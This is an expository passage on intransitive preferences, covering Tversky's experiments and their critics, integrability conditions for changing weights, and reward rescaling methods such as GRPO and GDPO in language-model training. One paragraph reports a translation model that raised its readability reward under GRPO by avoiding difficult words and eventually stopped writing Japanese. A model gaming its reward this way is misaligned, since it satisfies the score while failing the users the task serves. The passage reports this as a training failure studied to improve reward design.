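Whenever the additive difference model is transitive, then, some set of fixed weights would produce the same ranking. Gap-dependent weights can therefore change the ranking only if they also create cycles somewhere, though the cycles may involve options that never come up. The proof also assumes that scores vary continuously, and coarser scales can rule out cycles. If every objective is a yes-or-no check, the only possible gaps are −1, 0 and 1, and any difference function agrees with a straight line at those three points. Cycles become possible once an objective has three levels, as in the example of the three replies.

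The theorem also depends on adding the contributions. Bouyssou and Pirlot (2004), in *'Additive difference' models without additivity and subtractivity*, replace addition and subtraction with more general operations. They show that with no restrictions on the rule for combining the objectives, the model can represent any preference relation on a finite set of options. We therefore learn very little from a claim that somebody's weights depend on the pair unless we also know how they depend on it.

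### Ignoring small gaps

One simple way to produce a cycle with two objectives is to ignore small differences on the more important one. Tversky's example is an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that intelligence scores are not perfectly reliable. If two applicants' scores differ by more than a threshold, she chooses the one with the higher score. Otherwise she treats them as equally intelligent and chooses the more experienced one. Tversky called this rule a lexicographic semiorder. It is lexicographic because it considers the objectives in order of importance, much as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter, then their second. A semiorder is a ranking that ignores differences below a threshold.

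Suppose the threshold is one point and there are three applicants.

| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 6 |
| y | 3 | 4 |
| z | 4 | 2 |

Applicants x and y differ by only one point in intelligence, so x beats y on experience. Applicant y beats z for the same reason. But z scores two points higher than x in intelligence, so z beats x. Intelligence has no weight in the first two comparisons and all the weight in the third. Tversky treats the rule as a limiting case of the additive difference model, in which one difference function stays at zero up to the threshold and then jumps.

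A designer who lets helpfulness decide whenever two replies have nearly the same safety score is using the same rule. Giving safety priority does not itself create the cycle. In *Ordinal aggregation and strict preferences for multi-attributed alternatives* (2002), Bouyssou and Pirlot point out that lexicographic preferences are transitive when each objective has an ordinary ranking, with ties allowed, but can form cycles when the rankings are semiorders. The employer could therefore avoid cycles by sorting applicants into intelligence bands before comparing them. If scores of 1 and 2 form one band and scores of 3 and 4 another, y beats z on experience and both beat x on intelligence. The drawback is that a one-point difference in intelligence now decides between x and y but is ignored between y and z.

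Tversky thought that people follow rules like this outside the laboratory. He describes a man who plans to buy the simplest version of a car for $2,089. The salesman offers power steering for another $78, which seems negligible. The buyer then adds a radio for $47, power brakes for $64, and other extras until the car costs $2,593. He may then prefer the simplest car again, because he would not pay $504 for all the extras together.

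Comparing options one objective at a time is easier because differences on a single objective share the same units. Judging how much two applicants differ in brightness is easier than weighing brightness against experience. It is also easy to see when one option is at least as good on every objective and better on some, and the judge can cancel out differences that are about equal. Tversky expected people's method of comparison to depend on how the options are presented. He thought voters who hear each candidate's whole programme in turn are more likely to form an overall impression of each, while voters who hear all the candidates on one issue at a time are more likely to compare them issue by issue. Scoring each option separately guarantees transitive preferences, but comparing issue by issue does not.

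### Tversky's two experiments

People often make different choices when they face the same pair twice, so a single cycle may be an accident. Tversky therefore defined preferring x to y as choosing x over y more than half the time. The corresponding version of transitivity, called weak stochastic transitivity, requires that someone who chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, also chooses x over z at least half the time.

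Tversky's first experiment used five gambles. Gamble a offered a 7/24 chance of $5.00, and each later gamble raised the chance by 1/24 and cut the prize by 25 cents, ending with e, an 11/24 chance of $4.00. The average winnings rose from $1.46 for a to $1.83 for e. Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize, but to take the better chance when the gambles were far apart.

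In a preliminary session, 18 Harvard students chose between neighbouring gambles and between a and e. Tversky selected the 8 who mostly followed the predicted pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times between the two gambles in every pair, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember. At the end of each session, they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

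Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, all in the predicted direction, and the violations were statistically significant for five of them by Tversky's test. The first student, for example, chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent, but chose a over e only 15 per cent of the time. Another student explained afterwards that he went by the prize when the chances differed little and by the chances when they differed a lot. When Tversky asked whether this could make his choices intransitive, he answered, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

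The spacing of the gambles mattered. Tversky gave 36 other students the original set and two variants, and counted how many met the criterion from the preliminary session. Thirteen met it with the original gambles, 6 when he doubled the gaps in probability, and 8 when he reduced the gaps in prize money to 10 cents.

The second experiment asked 36 students to choose between imaginary college applicants, each with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. After a first round, Tversky selected 15 students whose choices fitted the threshold pattern. He estimated how large a gap in ability each of them ignored and gave them new applicants spaced to exploit it. In the second round, 30.7 per cent of the triples of applicants formed cycles. The lexicographic semiorder predicted 30.2 per cent. The best-fitting transitive model predicted 19.9 per cent, because random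 variation produces some cycles even when the underlying preferences are transitive.

The instructions may have contributed to this result. They told the students that intellectual ability would naturally matter most and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable, which is close to the employer's rule. In both experiments Tversky chose the people and options most likely to produce cycles. He acknowledged this, and said he was testing whether he could produce reliable cycles and under what conditions, not whether human preferences are transitive in general.

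### Cycles or changes of mind?

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that the evidence for cycles is much weaker than psychologists had assumed. They give the example of a student who meets his adviser three times a week and each time offers her a choice of two places. She chooses the alumni centre over the library two thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two thirds of the time. These choices violate weak stochastic transitivity, but she always picks the place closer to where she has been teaching. She teaches in a different building on each of the three days, and each day's ranking by distance is transitive. The cycle appears only when the days are combined, as in Condorcet's paradox, with days in place of voters.

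Tversky's students might have changed their weights from one pair to another, as he believed, or they might have used the same weights for every pair at any given moment but changed them over time. Only the first involves intransitive preferences. The second is like pooling comparisons from different tasks, and it can also happen with language models that give different answers on different occasions.

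Regenwetter and colleagues propose a test that allows a person's ranking to change over time, as long as it is transitive at each moment. A transitive ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps in a cycle, so the percentages for the three steps can add up to no more than 200. This condition is known as the triangle inequality. The adviser's figures add up to exactly 200, so she passes. Another adviser chooses A over B and B over C 90 per cent of the time each, and C over A 30 per cent of the time. He satisfies weak stochastic transitivity but fails the new test, because his figures add up to 210. With up to five options, if every triple passes the test, some mixture of transitive rankings is guaranteed to fit the data.

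Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's first experiment. Six of the 8 students broke at least one triangle inequality, but they counted only one violation as statistically significant. They also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using Tversky's gambles at modern prices and two new sets of gambles. Across the 54 combinations of student and set, they found two significant violations, both by the same student, which is about as many as chance alone would produce. Of 107 earlier data sets that pooled choices from many people, only 4 showed significant violations.

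They also object to measuring intransitivity by counting cyclic triples, as Tversky did in his second experiment. In a consistent ranking of the whole numbers from 0 to 101, reversing the pair 0 and 2 creates one cyclic triple, while reversing 0 and 101 creates 100. A person with many cyclic triples may therefore be only one choice away from a consistent ranking.

Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, argues that neither test can establish whether a person's preferences are transitive, because people also make mistakes. Someone might always prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and X to Z, but press the wrong button 10 per cent of the time on the first two pairs and 30 per cent of the time on the last. She would then choose X over Y 90 per cent of the time, Y over Z 90 per cent of the time, and Z over X 30 per cent of the time, which fails the triangle inequality although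 her preferences are transitive. Someone else could pass both tests despite having intransitive preferences two thirds of the time, if she spent a third of the time in one cycle, a third in the opposite cycle and a third in a transitive order.

Birnbaum solves this by asking each question twice in the same session and treating any change of answer as an error. If the error rate is e, the two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so if they differ 18 per cent of the time, the error rate is 10 per cent. He can then use the error rates to estimate how often each pattern of true preferences occurs.

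He applied this method to gambles designed to detect people who choose whichever option is more likely to pay more. In one set, X pays £15 with probability two thirds and £3 otherwise, Y always pays £10, and Z pays £27 with probability one third and £5 otherwise. X pays more than Y two thirds of the time, Y pays more than Z two thirds of the time, and Z pays more than X five ninths of the time. Twenty-two people answered each question 60 times over 30 sessions. Seven showed significant evidence of intransitive preferences at least part of the time, and 14 showed evidence that their true preferences had changed. The second result supports the idea that people change their minds, but it undermines the test used by Regenwetter and colleagues, which assumes that a person's repeated choices are independent draws from an unchanging distribution.

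Mistakes and changes of mind together still cannot explain the choices of Tversky's third student, whose violation Regenwetter and colleagues accept as significant. This student chose a over d 60 per cent of the time, d over e every time, and e over a 75 per cent of the time. Each figure is above 50, and they add up to 235, but no mixture of transitive rankings allows a total above 200. If mistakes are equally likely in both directions and happen less than half the time, they pull every figure towards 50, so the total without them would have been at least as high. Luck could still explain the result, since the sample had 20 choices per pair, but the test put the chance of a violation this large arising by luck at about 1 in 100. That is strong evidence for one person considered alone, but less striking for one of eight people selected because they seemed likely to cycle.

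### Weighing gaps or ignoring them

Ranyard, Montgomery and their collaborators have defended Tversky's conclusion by fitting explicit models of how cycles arise. *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences* (Ranyard, Montgomery and Konstantinidis, 2020) developed a simplified version of the additive difference model and found that it fitted most people's choices very well in six replications of the gambling experiment. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) compared this model with a threshold model on Tversky's data and four replications.

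Because the five gambles are evenly spaced, any two are between one and four steps apart. In the simplified model, the strength of a person's preference for the gamble with the larger prize is a₀ + a₁k, where k is the number of steps, and a logistic function converts this strength into the probability of choosing that gamble. If the strength changes sign between one step and four, preferences cycle. This model is compensatory, meaning a large enough advantage in one respect can make up for a disadvantage in another. The threshold model is noncompensatory, and its preference strength has one value below the threshold and another above it. The table gives the percentage of choices in which Tversky's first student chose the gamble with the larger prize, averaged over pairs the same number of steps apart, and the corresponding percentages from each fitted model.

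| Steps apart | Observed | Compensatory model | Threshold model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.3 | 82.3 | 74.3 |
| 2 | 65.0 | 63.7 | 74.3 |
| 3 | 42.5 | 39.7 | 33.4 |
| 4 | 15.0 | 19.8 | 33.4 |

The compensatory model follows the gradual decline with only two adjustable numbers. It fit 5 of the 6 students who violated weak stochastic transitivity in Tversky's experiment better than the threshold model did, and the other student worse.

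In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne found a mistake in Tversky's statistics and concluded that only one of the 8 students significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity. Ranyard and colleagues also reran this older test with more accurate methods and put the number at 3.

The five studies had 116 participants, and choices were available for 90 of them. For 41 of the 90, the best-supported model violated weak stochastic transitivity, even though transitive models were also compared. For 26 of those 41, it also violated the triangle inequalities, so changes of mind alone would not explain their choices. The 26 included none of the 18 people tested by Regenwetter and colleagues, but 11 of the 30 in another replication. Two of the studies had screened their participants for signs of intransitivity, so these figures do not show how common cycles are in the general population.

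The best evidence against chance is that, in four of the studies, people's other choices predicted who would violate weak stochastic transitivity. An intransitive model fit best for 19 of the 29 people expected to violate it, but for only 4 of the 31 others whose choices were available. Random variation would not make the same people stand out in both sets of choices, although a stable habit of switching between several transitive rankings might.

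Other researchers remain doubtful. *Risky decision making* (2016) reports that recent replications found few people who behaved as lexicographic semiorders predict, and that other experiments had directly contradicted those rules. These findings count against the threshold account more than against the compensatory model. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alos Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) still treat how to separate real cycles from noise as an open question.

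Among the 41 people in Ranyard and colleagues' comparison whose choices strongly supported an intransitive model, the evidence favoured the compensatory model for 31 and the threshold model for 4, and was inconclusive for 6. A threshold that shifted between trials could also produce a gradual decline like the first student's, so people may still ignore small gaps. But if the compensatory account is right, these people cycled even though they considered both the prize and the chance in every comparison. Telling a judge to consider every objective would then not be enough to make her preferences transitive.

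## What happens if the weights depend on how much of each objective is already achieved?

Weights that depend on how much of each objective is already achieved often don't cause cycles. Suppose a designer rates chatbots by multiplying their average safety by their average helpfulness. Each chatbot gets one number, so the ratings cannot form a cycle. Yet the value of a small improvement depends on the chatbot's current scores. At 2 on safety and 1 on helpfulness, a small rise in safety increases the product at a rate of 1, and a small rise in helpfulness increases it at a rate of 2. At 1 on safety and 2 on helpfulness, the rates are reversed. These rates are marginal weights, and every smooth utility function has them. Their ratios change with the levels reached unless the function is an increasing function of a weighted sum.

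A designer can also start from the weights, for example by deciding that helpfulness should count for more while the chatbot is still unhelpful. This is safe if some utility function has those marginal weights, up to a common factor, because each small improvement then increases that utility. Otherwise, an agent may improve at every step, as judged by the current weights, and still end up where it began.

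### Four improvements that lead back to the start

In this example, x, y and z are a chatbot's levels of safety, helpfulness and format, measured relative to its starting point, so a negative level means it has become worse. The weights are 2 − y, 1 and 1, so safety counts for less as the chatbot becomes more helpful. A designer considers four changes in turn.

| Step | Change in safety, helpfulness, format | Levels afterwards | Weight on safety | Gain, as the designer judges it |
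|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, −1.75 | 1, 0, −1.75 | 2 | 2 − 1.75 = 0.25 |
| 2 | 0, 1, −0.75 | 1, 1, −2.5 | 2, falling to 1 | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 |
| 3 | −1, 0, 1.25 | 0, 1, −1.25 | 1 | −1 + 1.25 = 0.25 |
| 4 | 0, −1, 1.25 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, rising to 2 | −1 + 1.25 = 0.25 |

The designer counts every step as a gain, yet the fourth restores the original chatbot. She adds a point of safety when she values it at 2 and gives it up when she values it at 1. Smaller steps would not remove the cycle. The weight on safety changes only during steps 2 and 4, when the safety score is constant, so a designer who updated her weights continuously would find the same gains.

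Suppose she instead accepts trades that leave her indifferent. She gives up 2 points of format for the safety and 1 for the helpfulness, then trades each back for 1 point of format. She ends up with 1 point less of format and everything else unchanged. The loop in the table splits that point into four gains of 0.25. *The Relationship between Consumer Theories with and without Utility Maximization* (Hosoya, 2024) recounts a similar example from 1950, the economist Paul Samuelson's "easily cheated" consumer, who accepts three even trades and ends up with less of every good.

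### The integrability condition

Economists call the search for a utility function that would produce such weights the integrability problem. In their version, the weights are a consumer's subjective values for goods, which depend on how much of everything she already owns. Giovanni Antonelli wrote the first monograph on the problem in 1886. In 1946 Jean Ville proposed a test, which weights pass if no closed path is an improvement at every point. Hurwicz and Richter (1979), in *Ville Axioms and Consumer Theory*, showed that this test is equivalent to Antonelli's condition, which is more technical and harder to interpret. Hosoya proves that if the weights do not change too abruptly, they pass Ville's test exactly when they come from a utility function.

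For three objectives with smooth weights w = (w₁, w₂, w₃), the condition is

w · curl w = 0

where

curl w = (∂w₃/∂y − ∂w₂/∂z, ∂w₁/∂z − ∂w₃/∂x, ∂w₂/∂x − ∂w₁/∂y)

The curl has one component for each pair of objectives. It is the difference between how fast the first objective's weight changes with the level of the second and how fast the second's weight changes with the level of the first. When the weights are the partial derivatives of a utility function, these two rates are always equal, so the curl is zero. If utility is safety times helpfulness, for example, an extra point of either adds 1 to the weight on the other.

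In the loop, an extra point of helpfulness lowers the weight on safety by 1, but an extra point of safety leaves the weight on helpfulness unchanged. The curl is therefore (0, 0, 1). Multiplying each component by the corresponding weight and adding the results gives w · curl w = 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. Since this is not zero, no utility function produces these weights.

The condition does not require the curl itself to be zero, because only the ratios of the weights determine which small changes are improvements. Suppose safety (x) and helpfulness (y) are the only objectives, with weights of 2 − y and 1. The weight on safety depends on helpfulness, but the weight on helpfulness doesn't depend on safety. As long as y is below 2, dividing both weights by 2 − y removes this mismatch and gives 1 and 1/(2 − y), which are the marginal weights of the utility function x − ln(2 − y). If format is a third objective,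 the same division makes the weight on format depend on helpfulness, while the weight on helpfulness still doesn't depend on format, so this pair is now mismatched. No other positive factor λ would work either, because multiplying all the weights by λ multiplies w · curl w by λ², and w · curl w is 1 here, so it can't become 0.

With two objectives, smooth positive weights always come from a utility function, at least near any given point. At each point, the trades that leave the agent indifferent lie along one line, and following these lines from point to point traces out an indifference curve. The curves do not cross, and every small improvement leads to a higher one, so a series of small improvements cannot return to the start. With three objectives, the trades that leave the agent indifferent form a small flat patch at each point instead of a line, and these patches may not fit together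 into surfaces.

With more than three objectives, the condition must hold for every group of three. Hosoya shows that with three or more objectives, the weights that satisfy it are "nowhere dense" among all possible weights, so an arbitrarily small adjustment can break any rule that satisfies it. But designers can ensure that a rule satisfies the condition by making each objective's weight depend only on its own level, because all the responses in the curl are then zero. The rule still satisfies the condition if the weights are then divided by their sum. JudgePanel's rule, which ties each reward's weight to the gap between its average and a target, satisfies the condition if nothing else affects the weights.

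### Adding up strengths of preference around a loop

A designer may have measured how strongly judges prefer one option to another but have no formula for the judges' weights. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) gives the corresponding test, part of a method known as HodgeRank. The strengths come from a single score for each option if and only if they sum to zero around every loop of comparisons.

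If each strength is a difference between two scores, the scores cancel around any loop, so the strengths sum to zero. Conversely, if every loop sums to zero, a designer can give one option a score of zero and find the score of any other by adding the strengths along a path to it, because every path gives the same answer. The four steps in the table sum to 1, so they fail this test. Jiang and colleagues compare the test to currency exchange, where changing money from one currency to a second, then a third, and back to the first should leave the amount unchanged.

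If the judges have compared every pair of options, checking loops of three is enough to detect any inconsistency. If some comparisons are missing, longer loops can still be inconsistent. Jiang and colleagues give an example in which the comparisons around every loop of three sum to zero but those around a loop of six do not.

The test is stricter than a ban on preference cycles. Suppose a beats b by 1, b beats c by 1, and a beats c by 1. These preferences give a consistent ranking, but their strengths sum to 1 instead of zero around the loop from a to b to c and back to a. Yes-or-no answers always fail the test. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the three comparisons around a loop sum to 3 or −3 when they form a cycle, and to 1 or −1 when they do not.

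The result also depends on how the judge scales the strength of her preferences. Let x be safety and y be helpfulness, both starting at zero, with weights of 2 − y on safety and 1 on helpfulness. Raising safety by a point, raising helpfulness by a point, then lowering safety and helpfulness back to zero in that order gives a total of 2 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 1. Measured by x − ln(2 − y), the same steps give 1 + 0.69 − 1 − 0.69 = 0. The two measures agree on which steps are gains, but only the second passes the test, because its changes sum to zero.

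### Large steps and reference points

Even with a good utility function, an agent can still cycle if it judges a large change by the weights at its starting point. For example, if utility is again the product of safety and helpfulness, the weights at (2, 1) are 1 and 2, so a move to (1, 2) looks like a gain of −1 + 2 = 1. At (1, 2) the weights are 2 and 1, so the move back also looks like a gain of 1. But both points have a utility of 2, and an agent that updated its weights along the way would see a gain in the first half of the move and an equal loss in the second. Rules that favour the neglected objective are prone to this error because the weight on that objective is highest at the start of the move. The agent can avoid the error by comparing the utilities of the two options directly.

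Weights that rise with achievement err in the other direction. In an example from Hosoya, each weight equals the level of its objective, and the weights come from a utility function equal to half the sum of the squared levels. The move from (2, 1) to (1, 2) now looks like a loss of 1, and so does the move back. If the levels must add up to 2, an agent at (1, 1) weights both objectives equally and sees no gain from a small trade between them, even though (1, 1) has the lowest utility of any available point.

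People's valuations depend on their starting point too. *On the theory of reference-dependent preferences* (Munro and Sugden, 2001) describes an experiment in which Jack Knetsch gave some people coffee mugs and others chocolate bars, then offered them a swap a few minutes later. People tended to keep whatever they had. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known theory of this behaviour in 1991. In their theory, people measure gains and losses from a reference point, often what they currently own. Losses count for more than equal gains, and each extra unit of loss hurts less than the one before.

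Munro and Sugden show that this theory allows cycles even with two goods. Their example moves a person from (1, 3) to (2, 2), then to (3, 1), and back to (1, 3). In each of the first two moves, she gains a unit of the first good, worth 12 to her, and loses a unit of the second, which counts as a loss of 10. The last move gives her two units of the second good, worth 17, and takes away two of the first. Losing one unit of the first good would count as a loss of 13, but losing two counts as a loss of only 14, so she has a net gain of 3. In this example the values depend only on the gaps between bundles, as in Tversky's additive difference model, except that gains and losses of the same size no longer cancel.

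Munro and Sugden knew of no evidence that people cycle in this way, and they thought it unlikely. Every step of a cycle requires leaving the current position, which people are reluctant to do. The same reluctance would stop the designer in the four-step loop. If she counted losses 25 per cent more heavily than gains, the loss from the first step would count as about 2.19 and the gain as only 2. But the lack of evidence only weakly supports their view, since they do not report an experiment designed to find such cycles.

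Their own theory rules out cycles by assumption. If preferences are also smooth, a long-run utility function underlies the person's choices. In the family of preferences they work out, this requires people to be at least as reluctant to trade one good for another as the long-run function implies. An agent that applies its starting weights to a large step is less reluctant than that, so it swaps back and forth between (2, 1) and (1, 2).

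### Reweighting rewards as training progresses

Several training methods for AI models change the weights as performance changes. *APEX* gives three reasons for doing so: some objectives provide stronger learning signals than others, progress on one may help or hinder another, and some stop improving early. At each step of the methods below, all the replies share the same weights, so their weighted totals cannot form a cycle. But over many steps, the model's path may not follow any fixed objective.

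Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, propose two methods and test them mainly on mathematics problems, with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. The first uses hypervolume, which is the volume of the region of score vectors that the best versions of the model so far dominate. If a new version enlarges that region by ΔHV, the method multiplies every total reward at the next step by

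0.5 + 1.5 tanh(ΔHV)

This multiplier is 0.5 when the new version adds nothing and approaches 2 when it adds a lot. It applies equally to all the objectives, so their relative weights never change, and the method optimizes the original weighted sum at a varying speed. The method did better than fixed-weight training on all three objectives in four of nine comparisons. Three of the nine used the training algorithm GRPO, which divides rewards by their spread within a group of replies. That division cancels any common multiplier, so it is unclear why the method should make a difference there.

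The second method does change the relative weights. At each step t, it multiplies the weight of objective i by an exponential and then rescales the weights to sum to one:

wᵢ(t) ∝ wᵢ(t−1) × exp(ηIᵢ/μ)

Here η is a learning rate, μ limits how fast the weights move, and Iᵢ measures how well the update that improves objective i agrees with the combined update for all objectives. An objective gains weight if it still has a lot of room to improve or if learning it helps the others. The table compares this method with fixed equal weights, using averages over the versions in each run that no other version dominated.

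| Training algorithm | Weights | Accuracy | Reply length in tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Equal | 0.830 | 861 | 0.960 |
| GRPO | Gradient-based | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |
| REINFORCE | Equal | 0.760 | 1336 | 0.850 |
| REINFORCE | Gradient-based | 0.802 | 1202 | 0.868 |
| RLOO | Equal | 0.820 | 847 | 0.937 |
| RLOO | Gradient-based | 0.820 | 701 | 0.980 |

Unrolling the update rule shows that the weights depend on the sum of all past values of Iᵢ. Two models with identical performance can therefore have different weights if their training histories differ, so the weights can't be derived from a utility function of the current levels. Lu and colleagues prove that the ratio between any two weights stays bounded if the learning rates have a finite sum. Their assumptions also imply that the weights would converge in a long enough run. Late in training, the method would then approximately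 follow a fixed weighted sum whose weights depend on the training history.

Stage-aware weighting, the method in *SAW* (2026), sets weights using only the current batch. Each reward's weight is proportional to its coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. When nearly all replies score alike on an objective, its weight shrinks.

For yes-or-no rewards, this rule follows a fixed objective if we ignore any normalization within groups. If a fraction p of replies succeed, the coefficient of variation is √((1 − p)/p), which is 2 at a success rate of 20 per cent and 0.5 at 80 per cent. Apart from the common rescaling, each weight depends only on its own objective's success rate, so the integrability condition holds for any number of objectives. The utility function is the sum of √(p(1 − p)) + arcsin √p over the objectives.

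With graded rewards, the weights depend on the spread of the scores as well as the levels reached, so they may not correspond to any fixed objective. One of the rewards in the tests of stage-aware weighting runs from −3 to 3. A model that always scores 0 has the same average as a model that scores 3 half the time and −3 otherwise. But after the method adds 3 to make the scores nonnegative, the first model has a coefficient of variation of 0 and the second has a coefficient of 1.

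Stage-aware weighting brought modest benefits. On a benchmark of calls to software tools, it raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 32.55 to 33.53 per cent under GRPO, and that of a 3-billion-parameter model from 36.27 to 36.35 per cent. Lu and colleagues' gradient-based method scored 33.41 and 35.60 per cent in the same tests and increased the time per training step by 159 to 189 per cent, while stage-aware weighting added less than 3 per cent.

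Training without a fixed objective does not necessarily cycle. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (2018) studies a rule that weights a secondary training goal by how well its gradient agrees with that of the main goal, and proves that the total change along a path can depend on the route. In its two-parameter example, moving right and then up gives a total of 3a, while moving up and then right gives 2a. The rule therefore fails the zero-sum test, but it cannot cycle in this example because every update points in the same direction along the first parameter and varies only in size.

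Hosoya proves a more worrying result about a consumer who knows only her current weights and keeps making small improvements within a budget. If the weights don't come from a utility function, some sequence of improvements cycles forever, although others may settle. A training run can cycle only if some objective gets worse along the way, because a model that improves on every objective cannot return to its starting point. The tool-calling runs in *SAW* show no sign of a cycle, since both rewards rose and then levelled off. But those runs had only two rewards, and a cycle would be more likely with three or more objectives in real conflict, as when Lu and colleagues trained two other models whose accuracy fell as their replies got shorter. They report that their methods brought limited gains in those cases, but they don't report any cycling.

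## What happens if rewards are rescaled by the set of options at hand?

A designer who fixes every weight in advance can still end up with weights that depend on the available options. This happens if she divides each objective's scores by their standard deviation among the current options, which measures how far the scores typically lie from their average, before weighting and adding them. Rescaling keeps an objective scored out of 30 from dominating one scored out of 3 just because its numbers are larger. But if objective i has weight wᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, one original point on it then adds wᵢ/σᵢ to the total. Adding or removing an option can change σᵢ, and therefore how many points on one objective make up for a point lost on another.

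### From GRPO to GDPO

This kind of rescaling has become common in training language models. Much of that training uses GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recounts, first appeared in the DeepSeekMath paper. The model writes a group of replies to one prompt, and a scorer gives each reply a reward R. The reply's advantage is

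A(x) = (R(x) − group mean of R) / (group standard deviation of R)

Training makes replies with positive advantages more likely and replies with negative advantages less likely. With several objectives, the reward R is usually their weighted sum. GRPO divides the whole sum by the same number for every reply in the group, so the other replies can change the size of two replies' advantages but never which is higher.

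With GRPO, the objective with the most variable scores can dominate training. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under GRPO, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters raised its readability score by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and eventually stopped writing Japanese at all. A judge model preferred its translations to those of the untrained model only 35.6 per cent of the time. Rescaling each reward separately within the group raised this figure to 68.8 per cent.

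Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a January 2026 paper from NVIDIA, use the same idea. GDPO first computes a separate advantage for each objective, then adds them with the designer's weights:

Aᵢ(x) = (rᵢ(x) − group mean of rᵢ) / σᵢ

A(x) = w₁A₁(x) + w₂A₂(x) + … + wₙAₙ(x)

A final step subtracts the average of A over the whole batch of prompts and divides by its standard deviation. The average is already zero, because each Aᵢ averages zero within its group, so this step changes only the size of the advantages. The group means also cancel when we compare two replies to one prompt:

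A(x) − A(y) = (w₁/σ₁)(r₁(x) − r₁(y)) + … + (wₙ/σₙ)(rₙ(x) − rₙ(y))

In *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) work out which objective GDPO's updates follow and find the same effective weights. A reward counts for more on prompts where it varies little, but contributes nothing where it does not vary at all. They add that the effect is small for yes-or-no rewards in groups of four replies, where the standard deviation is always 0.50 or 0.58 if the reward varies at all. In groups of 16, it ranges from 0.25, when one reply earns the reward, to 0.52, when half of them do, so the rarer reward counts for about twice as much.

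GDPO applies the same positive reward weights to every reply in a group, so its advantages rank the replies transitively and place a dominant reply above any reply it dominates. Ichihara and colleagues also prove that changing the units of any reward leaves the ranking within a group unchanged. This is because GDPO rescales each reward using the replies in the group, which is also why the ranking can change when the group does.

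### The case for GDPO

Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO loses information. Suppose a model writes two replies and there are two yes-or-no rewards. If one reply earns neither reward and the other earns one, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. It gives the same advantages if the second reply earns both rewards. In that case GDPO doubles them to −1.41 and 1.41, which seems right because the gap between the replies is larger.

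They trained models with both methods on tool calling, mathematics and coding. In tool calling, the rewards were for correct calls and format; in mathematics, for correct answers and staying within 4,000 tokens (words or word fragments); and in coding, for code that passes its tests, stays within the limit and runs without errors. The table gives some of the results in percentages.

| Test and model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
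|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Accuracy | 17.9 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| | Correct format | 4.7 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| | Over the length limit | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 7B | Accuracy | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| | Over the length limit | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| CodeContests, DeepSeek-R1 7B | Tests passed | 47.3 | 65.6 | 65.6 |
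| | Over the length limit | 83.0 | 19.3 | 15.8 |
| | Programs with errors | 29.7 | 3.9 | 2.5 |

Across three models and five mathematics benchmarks, GDPO broke the length limit less often than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and tied in one. Liu and colleagues also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, so larger leads produced larger advantages. On tool calls, models trained this way were nearly as accurate as those trained with ordinary GRPO, but they never learned the required format.

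Later comparisons are less favourable to GDPO. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained coding models of four sizes. Averaged over four benchmarks, GDPO and GRPO scored within 0.2 points of each other at three sizes, and GDPO led by 1.6 points at the largest. CorrGRPO, which divides the ordinary weighted sum by a shared number based on the correlations between rewards, beat both at every size. It keeps the ratios between the designer's weights, so a method can improve on GRPO without letting the group change those ratios. In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested models on science questions and found GDPO 3.5 points ahead of GRPO with one model, 0.1 ahead with another and 0.7 behind with a third. They describe GDPO as "a form of implicit reward weighting". *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical training log, reports that none of four variants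 with separately rescaled rewards beat its existing method, and attributes this to a diluted correctness signal.

Other teams have had more success with separate rescaling. Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LightningRL*, rewarded a model for both accuracy and speed, and found that separate rescaling made training steadier and left fewer replies with nearly identical advantages. *Multi-GRPO* (2025) tested whether changing a fixed weight could give the same benefit. It trained an image generator on three rewards. Raising the weight on one reward from 1 to 4, 7 or 10 improved that reward but worsened the other two, while separate rescaling gave a better balance. The test varied only one weight, so it does not rule out a better set of fixed weights.

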